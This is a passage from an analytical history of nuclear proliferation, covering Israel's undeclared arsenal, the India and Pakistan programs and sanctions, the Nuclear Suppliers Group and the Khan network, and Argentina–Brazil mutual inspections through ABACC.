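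Richard Nixon took office two months later. His senior officials agreed that Israel should sign the NPT and halt its weapons program, but they disagreed about how hard to push, as Burr and Cohen (2014) show in *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969*. The Pentagon wanted to threaten to hold back the Phantoms. David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, warned that without pressure the United States would join "a conspiracy with Israel." Kissinger, now Nixon's national security adviser, at first thought the jets could be useful leverage, but in a draft memorandum that July he also wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself." Nixon would not use the jets as leverage, so two of his officials had nothing to threaten Rabin with when they met him on July 29. They pressed him about the NPT and the meaning of "introduce," and he gave no answers.

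Nixon and Meir, who had become prime minister in March, met alone on September 26. No record of their conversation has turned up in either country's archives. When the American ambassador and an assistant secretary of state asked for the minutes, Kissinger wrote on their request that he had never seen any.

The evidence for a deal is therefore what the two governments did next, which the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) traces. In October Rabin told Kissinger that Israel would not become a nuclear power and would decide about the NPT after its election. In February 1970 he said that, in light of the September conversation, Israel had no intention of signing the treaty. The White House ended the visits to Dimona without telling the officials who arranged them, and as late as June one official was still trying to schedule the next visit.

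Cohen and Burr infer that Meir promised not to test or declare a weapon, and that Nixon promised to stop pressing her. Their account fits everything that followed, but it remains an inference. The documents show that Nixon gave up his leverage in July, so the September meeting may only have settled the terms of a decision he had already made. They don't show why he overruled his advisers. Kissinger's draft contains a plausible reason, but nobody knows whether Nixon read it.

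### The advantages of not saying so

Israel gave up very little under the arrangement. It kept its weapons, received the Phantoms, and could still frighten its enemies through rumors alone. Ben-Gurion had told the American ambassador in 1963 that it helped Israel if Arab governments were "worried rather than reassured."

Washington did not have to act as long as Israel stayed silent. Kissinger told Nixon that the administration could say "for the record" that Israel had assured it that Israel would remain a non-nuclear state as the NPT defines one. He took this to mean that Israel was privately accepting the treaty's main obligation. But the treaty counts a state as nuclear only if it exploded a device before 1967. Israel had not, so on a literal reading it could give that assurance with finished bombs in storage.

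American officials also had to keep quiet at home. By 1975 their intelligence agencies were convinced that Israel had the bomb, but the State Department would not tell Congress. Its officials feared that a leaked statement "would have the effect of fact" and cause trouble in the Middle East and among allies. According to Cohen and Burr, no president since Nixon has acknowledged the deal or the weapons, or pressed Israel to sign the treaty. Israel's arsenal already existed in 1969, and American tolerance meant that Israel could keep it without losing its main supplier of arms.

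### How many weapons Israel has

Kristensen and Korda estimate that Israel had about 90 warheads in January 2026, with significant uncertainty about their number and type. The figure depends partly on how much plutonium the Dimona reactor has made. In an appendix to the same yearbook, the International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates that Israel had 870 kilograms of plutonium at the beginning of 2025, give or take 100. That is enough for about 109 weapons at 8 kilograms each, the IAEA's "significant quantity". The panel assumes that since 1997 the reactor has been used part of the time to make tritium, a form of hydrogen used in some nuclear weapons. Without that assumption, the stock could be as high as 1,150 kilograms, enough for about 144 weapons. Israel may not have turned all of its plutonium into warheads.

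Israel may also have obtained about 300 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium illegally from the United States in or before 1965. According to the news agency JTA, Kissinger told Nixon in 1969 that the evidence was circumstantial. The question is still open.

Israel can probably deliver its weapons by aircraft and by Jericho ballistic missiles, and perhaps from submarines. In 2025 it stepped up construction at Dimona without disclosing the purpose. Kristensen and Korda think Israel might be building a new reactor to make plutonium, or some other facility for its nuclear forces.

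### Failure or containment

Kennedy wanted to keep Israel from getting the bomb, and by that standard American policy failed. Eight visits did not reveal the program, and Nixon, the one president who had both good intelligence about it and a shipment of jets to withhold, chose not to act. His choice also weakened the case for the new treaty, since Washington was asking other states to give up weapons it let Israel keep.

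A more favorable reading is that the understanding limited the damage. In 1963 Sherman Kent, the CIA's head of estimates, had predicted that an Israeli bomb would push the Arab states closer to the Soviet Union, and a State Department official thought they would have to acquire nuclear weapons of their own. No Arab state has tested a nuclear weapon or declared that it has one. On this view, Arab leaders could tolerate a rumored Israeli arsenal, but a public one would have humiliated them and forced them to respond.

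That is possible, but Egypt had a simpler reason for restraint. American intelligence had concluded in May 1963 that neither Egypt alone nor any combination of Arab states could build a nuclear weapon in the foreseeable future. Israel later used force to restrain other states, bombing reactors in Iraq and Syria and attacking nuclear sites in Iran. American reassurance, though false, probably helped keep the peace in the early years. In July 1963 the American ambassador to Cairo told Kennedy that assuring the Arabs Dimona was not producing weapons had helped calm talk of a pre-emptive attack on it.

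The containment argument depends on Israel's secrecy, which could also have ended before Nixon and Meir met. In the crisis before the 1967 war, Israel planned to set off one of its new nuclear devices as a demonstration if its survival was in danger. It won the war in six days without carrying out the plan, which stayed secret for fifty years.

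## India and Pakistan: two rivals that built weapons under sanctions

Unlike Israel, which avoided punishment by never testing or declaring a weapon, India and Pakistan both tested weapons in 1998 and announced that they had them. India had already exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Other governments cut off aid, loans or nuclear supplies to the two countries at various times, but neither gave up its program.

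### India looks for protection from China

India had lost a border war to China in 1962, so China's first nuclear test in October 1964 alarmed it more than most countries. K. R. Narayanan, a China specialist in the foreign ministry, called the test a "crisis in our national destiny" in a paper that November. The Wilson Center's *Hawks and Doves* describes the paper as perhaps the first argument for an Indian weapons program. Narayanan was president when India tested weapons in 1998. Other officials, including L. K. Jha, the prime minister's secretary, saw a role for American forces in the region to balance China's.

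Homi Bhabha, who ran India's atomic energy program, said on the radio that 50 bombs would cost less than 100 million rupees, or about $21 million. The year before, the CIA had estimated that even a minimal program would cost at least $140 million. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed building a bomb, but he let Bhabha study an underground explosion for "peaceful purposes." Shastri also asked whether the nuclear powers would protect states without nuclear weapons. India wanted to stay outside both Cold War blocs, so it hoped for a joint promise from Washington and Moscow.

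In 1967 Jha and Vikram Sarabhai, Bhabha's successor, toured the capitals of the nuclear powers to ask for a security guarantee. According to minutes printed in the Indian magazine Frontline, Jha told the Americans that India was staying out of the NPT because of the threat from China and because the treaty would curtail nuclear technology that gave India "confidence and prestige." A security guarantee could have addressed only the threat from China.

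India did not get a security guarantee. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain offered a security assurance, a weaker promise that did not oblige them to defend it. They would declare in a Security Council resolution that they intended to help any NPT member that faced a nuclear attack or threat.

India publicly rejected the NPT as discriminatory. A top-secret paper for Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, *Note from Ambassador M.A. Husain, 'NPT and Security Assurances'* (1968), is more candid. Husain called India's complaint that the treaty let the existing powers go on making weapons "purely tactical," because the treaty dealt only with the spread of weapons to new states. He took more seriously the objection that the treaty was only weakly linked to disarmament. He also admitted that India's distinction between peaceful and military explosions was "scientifically untenable." Six years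 later, India used that distinction to describe its own test.

Husain found the assurance inadequate because it covered only treaty members and bound nobody to act. But he advised the government not to overemphasize the threat from China. If China were India's main reason for refusing to sign, he reasoned, the nuclear powers could remove that reason by offering stronger assurances, and talk of the threat might also encourage Indians who wanted a bomb. So by 1968, a better guarantee would probably not have brought India into the treaty.

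*NPT@50*, from the Indian defense research institute IDSA, concludes from the archives that idealistic language about disarmament concealed the pursuit of national interests. That fits Husain's advice. The complaint was still accurate, because the treaty requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons.

### Plutonium from a peaceful reactor

Canada agreed in 1956 to supply India with a research reactor, Cirus, at Trombay near Bombay. Stewart (2025) notes in *Finally a functional regime* that the sale had no safeguards, partly because the two governments agreed on it before the IAEA existed. The United States supplied the heavy water. India promised both suppliers that it would use their help for peaceful purposes, and then built its own reprocessing plant at the same site.

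In 1968, according to the Indian news site Firstpost, Canadian inspectors were unnerved by data showing that India had taken some fuel out of the reactor early enough for its plutonium to be weapons-grade. They thought India could produce up to 12 kilograms a year, one and a half times the IAEA's significant quantity. According to *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a State Department cable sent on the day of the test, Canada's nuclear regulator thought by 1972 that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and write it off as scrap or processing losses.

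Both suppliers, the United States and Canada, had objected in advance. In October 1970 the State Department told India that nobody could distinguish a peaceful explosion from a weapons test, and that either would break their agreements. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned India not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. India never accepted that "peaceful" use ruled out all nuclear explosions.

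Gandhi and a few advisers and scientists made the decision in secret. *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (National Security Archive, 2011) quotes a tentative chronology by the historian George Perkovich. In his view, support for a device had solidified by late 1971, concentrated work on its parts began in spring 1972, and Gandhi approved the final preparations that September. She had also received intelligence that Pakistan had decided early in 1972 to develop weapons.

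In *India's Nuclearisation Process*, Chakma attributes India's 1974 and 1998 tests to a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive preparations frighten its neighbor into making its own. China's test frightened India, and India's frightened Pakistan. This explains well why India wanted the option of a bomb, but it explains the timing of the 1974 test less well. India had no way to deliver a bomb to China's main cities, and State Department analysts wrote in 1972 that a test would have "negligible" strategic significance. They thought the strongest incentive to test might be the status of a nuclear power.

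India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert on May 18, 1974, and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. It surprised the United States. In August 1972, American intelligence agencies had put the odds that India had decided to test at "roughly even," but a later review found that their evidence supported 60–40 odds in favor. A Japanese diplomat had told the Americans two months earlier that India had decided to test and would use the Thar Desert, but they discounted this because his foreign ministry did not officially share his view. Nixon and Kissinger had little interest in Indian proliferation, and reporting on it declined in the 20 months before the test.

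Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India after the test. The Soviet Union had tried to discourage the test but did not criticize it afterwards, and supplied some of what Canada had withheld. India waited more than a decade before it began assembling an arsenal.

### Exporters form the Nuclear Suppliers Group

After India's 1974 test, the CIA listed ten more countries with both the potential and the incentive to build nuclear weapons, as Robichaud notes in Asterisk. Secretary of State Kissinger told Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards on the heavy water supplied to India had been "lousy" too.

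The NPT already required safeguards on exports of nuclear materials and equipment, but not technology. France, a major exporter, had refused to sign it. A committee of treaty members under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger was listing goods that would trigger safeguards, but members worried that France would sell the same goods without safeguards. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes the months of secret talks that brought France into a new group. Kissinger promised the French that the group would decide by consensus, meet confidentially and leave existing contracts alone.

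The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada, West Germany and Japan first met in London in April 1975. By the end of the year they had agreed to sell listed items only under safeguards, to have buyers promise not to use them for explosions of any kind, and to show "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Each government was to apply these common policies itself, and no treaty required it to do so.

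The supplier states could not agree on full-scope safeguards. Canada wanted them to sell only to countries that let inspectors into all their nuclear plants. France wanted to require inspections only for the goods sold and anything made with them, arguing that Canada's rule would impose the NPT on states that had rejected it. The suppliers decided by consensus, so France could block Canada's rule, and its own version prevailed. A country could then buy an inspected reactor and run a weapons plant next to it, as long as no supplier had helped build that plant.

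The United States and Canada threatened to withhold nuclear technology from countries that had signed the NPT but not ratified it. Italy, South Korea and Japan all ratified within about two years of the Indian test. Their ratification may have mattered as much as the new export rules, since all three had the industry to build weapons.

After September 1977, the suppliers did not meet again until March 1991. France opposed further meetings, and the Carter administration had started a separate international study of reprocessing.

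### Pakistan's decision and Khan's suppliers

In December 1971 India defeated Pakistan in a two-week war, taking about 90,000 prisoners and helping East Pakistan become independent as Bangladesh. Pakistan had been an American ally since the 1950s, but the alliance did not prevent the defeat. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who took power days after the surrender, gathered scientists in the city of Multan in January 1972 and told them he wanted a bomb. He had said in 1965 that Pakistanis would "eat grass or leaves" to get one. Bhutto's decision came more than two years before India's first nuclear test, so the test added urgency to Pakistan's program but did not cause it.

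Pakistan first tried the plutonium route and ordered a reprocessing plant from France. In 1976 Kissinger offered Bhutto attack aircraft if he would give up the plant, and Bhutto refused. France backed out of the sale under American pressure, but by then Pakistan had another route to a bomb.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for an Amsterdam firm that supplied Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. His work included translating German centrifuge documents. He wrote to Bhutto in 1974 to offer his help, and according to Stewart he passed on Urenco's designs the same year. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 and was soon running an enrichment project at Kahuta, near Islamabad. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him of attempted espionage in his absence, but judges overturned the verdict because prosecutors had not properly served the summons. In 2005 Ruud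 Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said the CIA had twice asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan because it wanted to keep watching him.

Pakistan had the designs but could not yet make many of the parts. Khan knew which European companies supplied Urenco, and his buyers went to the same firms. They generally ordered components one at a time, through front companies and middlemen, and claimed innocent uses for them. The suppliers' list covered goods made specially for nuclear use. Khan's buyers concentrated on dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses and which exporters could usually sell legally.

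Britain's attempt to stop one such purchase shows how well this worked. British officials learned as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, devices that control the frequency of electric current. Many factories use them, but some high-frequency models can also power centrifuges. The officials first asked manufacturers not to sell to Pakistan. They did not settle on an export control until late 1978, despite a trade official's fear that it would hurt other British exports. They then had to approach other governments one by one because the suppliers' group no longer met, and they hesitated to involve Moscow in case it exploited the matter. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978, while the parallel American campaign was still concentrating on reprocessing plants.

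From the late 1980s Khan and his middlemen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through companies in Dubai and, later, a parts factory in Malaysia. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted one of the network's shipments to Libya. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day but kept him under house arrest. The government said he had acted without its approval. Khan later withdrew the confession and said he had taken the blame for others. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him, so they could not establish how much the army knew.

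The suppliers closed the main gaps in 1992, after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret program. They agreed on controls for dual-use goods and made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new sales. By then France had decided to join the NPT.

### American aid and the Pressler Amendment

The United States had a law against aiding countries that imported enrichment technology without full safeguards, and President Jimmy Carter applied it to Pakistan in April 1979. Eight months later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the Americans needed Pakistan as a supply route for the Afghan resistance.

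| Date | American decision | Pakistan's program at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | Cut most aid, worth tens of millions of dollars a year | Building the Kahuta plant |
| Early 1980 | Offered $400 million over two years, which Pakistan refused | Still building it |
| 1981 | Agreed on $3.2 billion over six years and the sale of 40 F-16 fighters | Preparing to enrich uranium |
| 1987 | Proposed a further $4 billion over six years | Able to build a bomb, according to its president |
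| October 1990 | Ended most aid, worth more than $500 million a year | Had the parts for at least one weapon |

General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto in 1977, dismissed Carter's offer as "peanuts" and got eight times as much from Ronald Reagan. The aid required Congress to suspend the law that Carter had applied. Reagan's officials argued that Pakistan would feel less need for a bomb if it had modern conventional weapons. In 1984 Reagan asked Zia not to enrich uranium beyond 5 percent, but Pakistan soon exceeded that limit.

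In 1985, Congress adopted the Pressler Amendment, which allowed aid and arms sales to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that the country had no nuclear explosive device and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. Pakistan could make every component of a bomb and still qualify, provided it did not possess a complete one. The amendment's supporters had offered it as a milder alternative to a stricter proposal, and it allowed aid to continue for five years, though it later became famous as a punishment.

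Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush made the certification every year through 1989. The aid continued after Zia told *Time* magazine in March 1987 that Pakistan could build a bomb whenever it wished, and after the United States arrested a Pakistani-born Canadian that July who was trying to buy special steel for Kahuta.

In October 1990, about twenty months after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan, Bush declined to certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Pakistanis believed, with reason, that Washington had acted only once it no longer needed their help against the Soviets. The administration could answer that the evidence had also changed, since American intelligence believed Pakistan had advanced its weapons program during a crisis with India that spring. The Soviet withdrawal and the new evidence probably both mattered, though Washington had overlooked a good deal of earlier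 evidence during the war.

The cutoff hurt Pakistan, which had paid about $658 million for 28 F-16s that the United States then kept in storage in Arizona. But it came after Pakistan had made its fissile material, too late to stop the program from succeeding. Carter had acted early enough, but he had very little money to withhold. Reagan could have withheld far more, but he needed Pakistan's help. Pakistan also had a reason to want the bomb that aid could not remove, because India was much larger and had already split the country in two. Pakistan did not test a weapon during the years of aid, which is the strongest defense of Reagan's policy, but it also did not test one in the first seven years of sanctions.

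### The tests of 1998

India almost tested again in 1995, but American satellites spotted the preparations and the Clinton administration persuaded it not to proceed. The NPT's members had just made the treaty permanent, and governments were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, so Indian officials feared that they would soon be unable to test without unacceptable consequences. The Hindu nationalist BJP came to power in March 1998 after promising to add nuclear weapons to India's arsenal.

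India set off three nuclear devices on May 11, 1998, and two more on May 13. Its engineers had learned in 1995 what U.S. satellites could see, so they hid their work. Richelson, in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, finds the official explanations for missing the 1974 and 1998 tests strikingly similar.

President Bill Clinton then tried to persuade Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, not to respond. His envoys offered the F-16s and repeal of the Pressler Amendment, but not a security guarantee against India. Sharif faced intense pressure at home, and Pakistan announced five tests on May 28 and a sixth on May 30.

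American law required sanctions on both countries. Washington ended most economic aid, arms sales and government credit, and worked with other rich countries to delay World Bank loans. Japan, a major donor to both, suspended new aid. India could manage without this money. That August it raised more than $4 billion by selling bonds to Indians living abroad. Pakistan's finances were much weaker, and on the day of its first tests the government froze about $11 billion in foreign-currency bank accounts to stop a run on its reserves.

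The United States began easing the sanctions within two months. American wheat farmers did not want to lose the Pakistani market, and in July Congress exempted credit for farm exports. That autumn it gave Clinton the power to waive other measures, and he let the International Monetary Fund rescue Pakistan from default. President George W. Bush lifted the remaining nuclear sanctions on both countries on September 22, 2001, eleven days after the attacks on New York and Washington, when he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. The sanctions had lasted three years and four months. India and Pakistan had still not signed the NPT or the test ban, though they have not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998.

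### Nuclear trade for India

In July 2005 Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would seek full civilian nuclear cooperation with India. India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under permanent IAEA safeguards. It also promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, accept an Additional Protocol and shut down the Cirus reactor, which closed in 2010.

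The full-scope rule of 1992 barred nuclear sales to India, because India would never open all its plants to inspectors. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group granted India an exception. Any member could have blocked it under the consensus rule that Kissinger had conceded to France. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for tighter conditions but gave way under heavy American pressure. Congress approved the agreement in October. India could now buy reactors and uranium without joining the NPT or giving up any weapons.

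Opponents thought this exception rewarded defiance. Treaty members had given up nuclear weapons and opened all their plants to inspection to get nuclear trade, and India got much of the same trade while keeping its weapons and leaving eight reactors uninspected. Imported fuel would also free Indian uranium for bombs, a benefit that the Indian strategist K. Subrahmanyam had openly pointed out in 2005. Pakistan asked for a similar agreement and did not get one.

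Supporters replied that thirty years of denying India nuclear trade had not disarmed it, and that inspectors would now see more of its program than before. They also pointed out that India, unlike Khan, had not sold weapons technology to others. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, backed the agreement for similar reasons. The inspections are a limited gain because they do not cover the military plants and so cannot cap the arsenal.

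It is harder to tell whether the deal led India to build more weapons. In 2008, India had an estimated 60 to 70 warheads and Pakistan about 60. Both arsenals have nearly tripled since. Pakistan's grew without a similar deal, though Pakistan may have expanded it partly because it feared India's new fuel supply. The deal's commercial results have been modest. No American company has finished a reactor in India since 2008, but Canada, which had stopped supplying India's nuclear program after the 1974 test, began selling it uranium again in 2015.

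### Two arsenals and the fighting of May 2025

Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 India had about 190 warheads, slightly more than a year earlier, and Pakistan about 170, roughly unchanged. India has long stored its warheads apart from its missiles, but they think it may have started to send a few warheads to sea on one submarine. Both countries are developing missiles that can each carry several warheads. India increasingly builds longer-range missiles with China in mind, while Pakistan remains concerned mainly with India.

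Nuclear weapons have not stopped India and Pakistan from fighting. In 1999, a year after the tests, Pakistani soldiers crossed the dividing line in Kashmir near Kargil, and the two armies fought for about two months. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on May 7 India attacked targets inside Pakistan. Four days of air and missile strikes followed before a ceasefire. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, counts the fighting as one of six armed conflicts between states in 2025.

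Kristensen and Korda call it the most significant armed conflict between India and Pakistan in decades. India used conventional weapons to hit Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions. Pakistan had built its bomb to offset India's larger army, but the bomb did not deter these strikes. India's bomb also did not deter whoever planned the attack on the tourists, or the Pakistani soldiers at Kargil.

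A more hopeful reading is that nuclear weapons helped keep the fighting small. Neither country has attempted a large invasion since both acquired them, and in 2025 both took deliberate steps to keep the conflict conventional. Fear of escalation must have contributed, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the two countries also avoided a major war from 1971 until the late 1980s, before Pakistan had a usable weapon. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of these every January. The agreement covers reactors and fuel plants, but not the kind of bases India struck in 2025.

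## Argentina and Brazil: two rivals that opened their programs to each other

Like India and Pakistan, Argentina and Brazil were neighbors and rivals that refused to sign the NPT. In the 1970s both began secret work on enriching uranium. Neither built a weapon, and by the end of 1991 they were inspecting each other's nuclear plants.

Generals ruled both countries when the secret work began. They resented the NPT, which in their view reserved nuclear technology for the states that already had bombs. They also did not fully join the Treaty of Tlatelolco, a 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in Latin America. Both governments wanted a nuclear industry that no foreign supplier could shut down.

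Much of the evidence comes from a meeting in Rio de Janeiro in March 2012, where historians questioned retired officials from both countries about their own declassified cables. Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler (2015) published the transcript in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* and warn that the officials tended to remember the cooperation as smoother than the documents show.

### Secret plants under military rule

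The Carter administration suspended the supply of enriched uranium for a reactor that Argentina had built in Peru. Argentine officials gave this as their reason for building a secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. The plant used porous barriers instead of centrifuges. In November 1983, a few weeks before the generals gave up power, the government announced that it could enrich uranium there on a pilot scale.

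Brazil first tried to buy enrichment and reprocessing technology through a 1975 deal with West Germany, but President Carter persuaded the Germans to withhold both, according to *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor 2015). In 1979 Brazil started a second program that was not open to inspectors, which became known as the parallel program. The army, navy and air force each had their own laboratories, which Spektor attributes to rivalry over tight budgets rather than strategy. The program bought small amounts of highly enriched uranium from China and centrifuge parts and blueprints in Europe. Its core funding came from trading uranium concentrate to Iraq for oil.

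The navy made the most progress. It developed centrifuges at its Aramar site in Iperó, in the state of São Paulo, and in 1987 Brazil announced that it could enrich uranium. The navy wanted the technology to fuel submarines. In August 1986 the newspaper Folha de São Paulo reported that the air force had drilled two large shafts at Cachimbo, a remote site in the Amazon, to test nuclear explosives.

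### Whether either government decided to build a bomb

In September 1982, an American intelligence estimate warned that if Argentina or Brazil built a nuclear device, the other might try to get one as quickly as possible, according to Americas Quarterly's *The Long View* (2015). On September 18, 1990, Brazil's president, Fernando Collor, seemed to confirm suspicions of a Brazilian bomb project when he flew photographers to Cachimbo and closed the test shaft there while the heads of the three armed services watched. The New York Times reported the closure as a first step in dismantling such a project. But Brazilians do not agree that there ever was one, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Looking Back at Brazil's Boreholes* (2014).

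The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found no sign in Brazil of a dedicated weapons program like Israel's or South Africa's. It concluded that the government and the armed forces had agreed only to develop the technology, and that a narrow faction wanted a bomb. Spektor says the navy, which won the struggle for money and control, argued against weapons. He thinks the parallel program was meant to enrich uranium only to low levels, though he admits that documents about it are scarce.

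The shafts are hard to reconcile with this view. Brazil told Argentina that they were for storing nuclear waste, and it denied until 1990 that it had a test site. But a shaft is the easy part of a nuclear test, and Brazil had not made the fissile material for one. The best guess is probably that of Roberto Ornstein, who ran international affairs at Argentina's atomic energy commission. He thought at the time that someone in one of the armed services might have taken an early step on his own initiative.

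Both governments also claimed a right to set off "peaceful" nuclear explosions, the label India had used for its 1974 test. An official could therefore favor building a device and sincerely deny wanting a weapon. Wrobel argues in *Brazil, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Latin America as a Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone* that Brazil had no clear project to build a bomb. Even without such a project, a government could keep open the option of an explosion.

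There is less evidence against Argentina. After it lost the Falklands War to Britain in 1982, some officers discussed whether nuclear weapons could help Argentina take the islands, but the military government collapsed the next year. Neither country was anywhere close to a full weapons program, according to Americas Quarterly, and foreign intelligence agencies had overestimated both. Argentina and Brazil therefore gave up much less than Sweden, which had mainly lacked plutonium.

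### How the opening began

The two governments' worst quarrel in the 1970s was over the water of the Paraná River, where Brazil was building the Itaipu dam a few kilometers upstream of the Argentine border. Argentina fought the project at the United Nations and elsewhere. Between 1967 and 1979, officials tried four times to draft a nuclear agreement, three times on Brazil's initiative, and failed each time.

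An American congressman, Paul Findley, suggested in 1977 that Argentina and Brazil inspect each other. He thought this could calm suspicions abroad even if both stayed outside the NPT. Brazil's foreign ministry dismissed the idea at once, but the Argentines liked it and kept coming back to it in later years.

The military governments settled the river dispute in 1979. In May 1980 General João Figueiredo became the first Brazilian president to visit Argentina since 1935. He and General Jorge Videla signed a nuclear cooperation agreement. It covered exchanges of technology and did not let either country inspect the other, but it brought their scientists and officials into regular contact.

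That contact was useful when Argentina revealed the Pilcaniyeu plant. Argentina told Brazil's government before it told the rest of the world. The news was still a surprise, and Folha warned on its front page that Argentina could now build a nuclear weapon. But a diplomat at Brazil's embassy in Buenos Aires studied the plant's electricity supply and concluded that it was too small to run the compressors for enrichment on a significant scale. Brazil responded by putting more effort into its own centrifuges, but took no more hostile action.

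Raúl Alfonsín, Argentina's first elected president after the dictatorship, wanted to go further, and in March 1985 he proposed mutual inspections. Brazil was just returning to civilian rule under José Sarney, who turned the proposal down but accepted a joint working group. The two presidents met at Foz do Iguaçu in November 1985 and declared that their nuclear programs were purely peaceful. During the trip, Alfonsín asked to visit the Itaipu dam to show that the old quarrel was over. About a month before the meeting, Brazilian military planes had twice left their planned routes to fly over Pilcaniyeu, so Brazil's armed forces evidently trusted Argentina less than the declaration implied.

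When Folha reported on the Cachimbo shafts the next year, Alfonsín's government accepted the explanation about nuclear waste. Adolfo Saracho, the Argentine diplomat in charge of nuclear affairs, recalled that relations were very good and that his government didn't ask for more. Participants at a 1996 workshop had described the shafts as a serious concern to officials and scientists on both sides, so Saracho's later account may understate the concern. Argentina did, however, continue the talks.

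Sarney toured Pilcaniyeu in July 1987, and Alfonsín visited the Brazilian navy's plant at Iperó in April 1988. That November Sarney also saw Argentina's reprocessing plant at Ezeiza. The presidents could not verify on these tours how much uranium a plant had enriched, but the visits did create pressure for more openness. Rex Nazareth, the head of Brazil's nuclear commission, had expected this and advised against the visits for that reason.

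### How ABACC works

Carlos Menem of Argentina and Fernando Collor of Brazil, both elected president in 1989, turned the visits into a system of inspections. Experts from both countries had spent years designing the system in joint working groups, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The legal steps followed quickly.

| Date | Step | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| November 1990 | Declaration on a common nuclear policy | A shared accounting system and mutual inspections |
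| July 1991 | Bilateral agreement, signed in Guadalajara | A joint inspectorate and a ban on all nuclear explosives, "peaceful" ones included |
| December 1991 | Quadripartite Agreement with the inspectorate and the IAEA | IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material, in force from March 1994 |
| 1994 | Both join the Treaty of Tlatelolco fully | A regional ban on nuclear weapons |
| 1995 and 1998 | Argentina, then Brazil, joins the NPT | A global commitment |

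In January 1991 Argentina and Brazil exchanged lists of their nuclear plants and material and began trial inspections, half a year before they signed the agreement that created the inspectorate. In the Institute for Science and International Security's *ABACC*, a participant recalls that the technical staff were very surprised.

The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro, must verify that all nuclear material in both countries is used peacefully (Marzo, 2021). Its accounting is much like the IAEA's, but it sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. By 2000 it had carried out 1,000 inspections.

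Neighbors make good inspectors because they have the most to lose if the other country cheats. They can also learn enough about each other's programs to tell whether a delay is meant to deceive. But two neighbors could agree to overlook each other's violations, and other governments would have no way to tell. The IAEA's involvement addresses this risk. *The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers* (Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, 2012) describes how IAEA inspectors visit the plants jointly with ABACC's. The two agencies also audit the accounts together, using software that ABACC developed.

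When Brazil opened an industrial enrichment plant at Resende in 2004, it refused to let inspectors see the centrifuges, saying it had to guard against industrial espionage. Inspectors can measure the uranium that enters and leaves without seeing the centrifuges, but they learn less about what the machines could do. The IAEA remained critical of the policy.

### Why they opened up

Generals settled the river dispute and signed the first nuclear agreement, three years before Argentina had an elected president and five before Brazil had a civilian one. The return to civilian rule, a popular explanation for the cooperation, therefore doesn't fit the dates well. Civilian leaders introduced the inspections, and they had domestic reasons to want them. Alfonsín was trying to control an unruly army. Sarney had become president only because the president-elect had died, and he used the agreements to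 assert his authority over the officers who ran the nuclear program. Brazil's armed forces kept more power than Argentina's, which had just lost a war, and this helps explain why Brazil was usually the slower partner.

Economic motives explain the later steps better than the earlier ones. Both countries had high inflation and heavy debts in the 1980s, and their finance ministries thought the nuclear programs wasted money and frightened off foreign investors. Menem and Collor had promised to end inflation and open their economies, and they completed the inspection system by the end of 1991. Their decisions fit a theory that links economic openness to nuclear restraint. But Pakistan had already shown that a shortage of money does not stop a government that badly wants a bomb.

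The United States denied Argentina and Brazil nuclear technology, which gave them a reason to build secret plants that were harder to monitor than the ones they had wanted to buy. But American pressure also gave them a shared grievance. Their diplomats had long worked together against the export rules, and they came to see cooperation as a way to resist demands to join the NPT. Both countries still joined within seven years of creating ABACC, after their own inspectors had made outside inspection much less alarming.

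The most persuasive explanation for why neither country built a bomb is that neither seriously expected the other to attack. Their armies had plans for a war, but the two had not fought each other for more than a century. Argentina's main threats were Chile, with which it nearly went to war in 1978, and Britain. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) concludes that the rivalry was political and never became nuclear. The retired officials had an interest in saying so, and the flights over Pilcaniyeu show some suspicion. But the cables and the mild reaction to each secret plant support their account. Nobody knows whether that calm would have lasted if either plant had been large enough to supply material for a weapon.

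Argentina and Brazil didn't need a bomb because the risk of war between them was low. They trusted each other enough to do without inspections. They let in inspectors because they also had to convince foreign suppliers and lenders, who didn't share that trust, that their programs were peaceful.

### Brazil's submarine and the Additional Protocol

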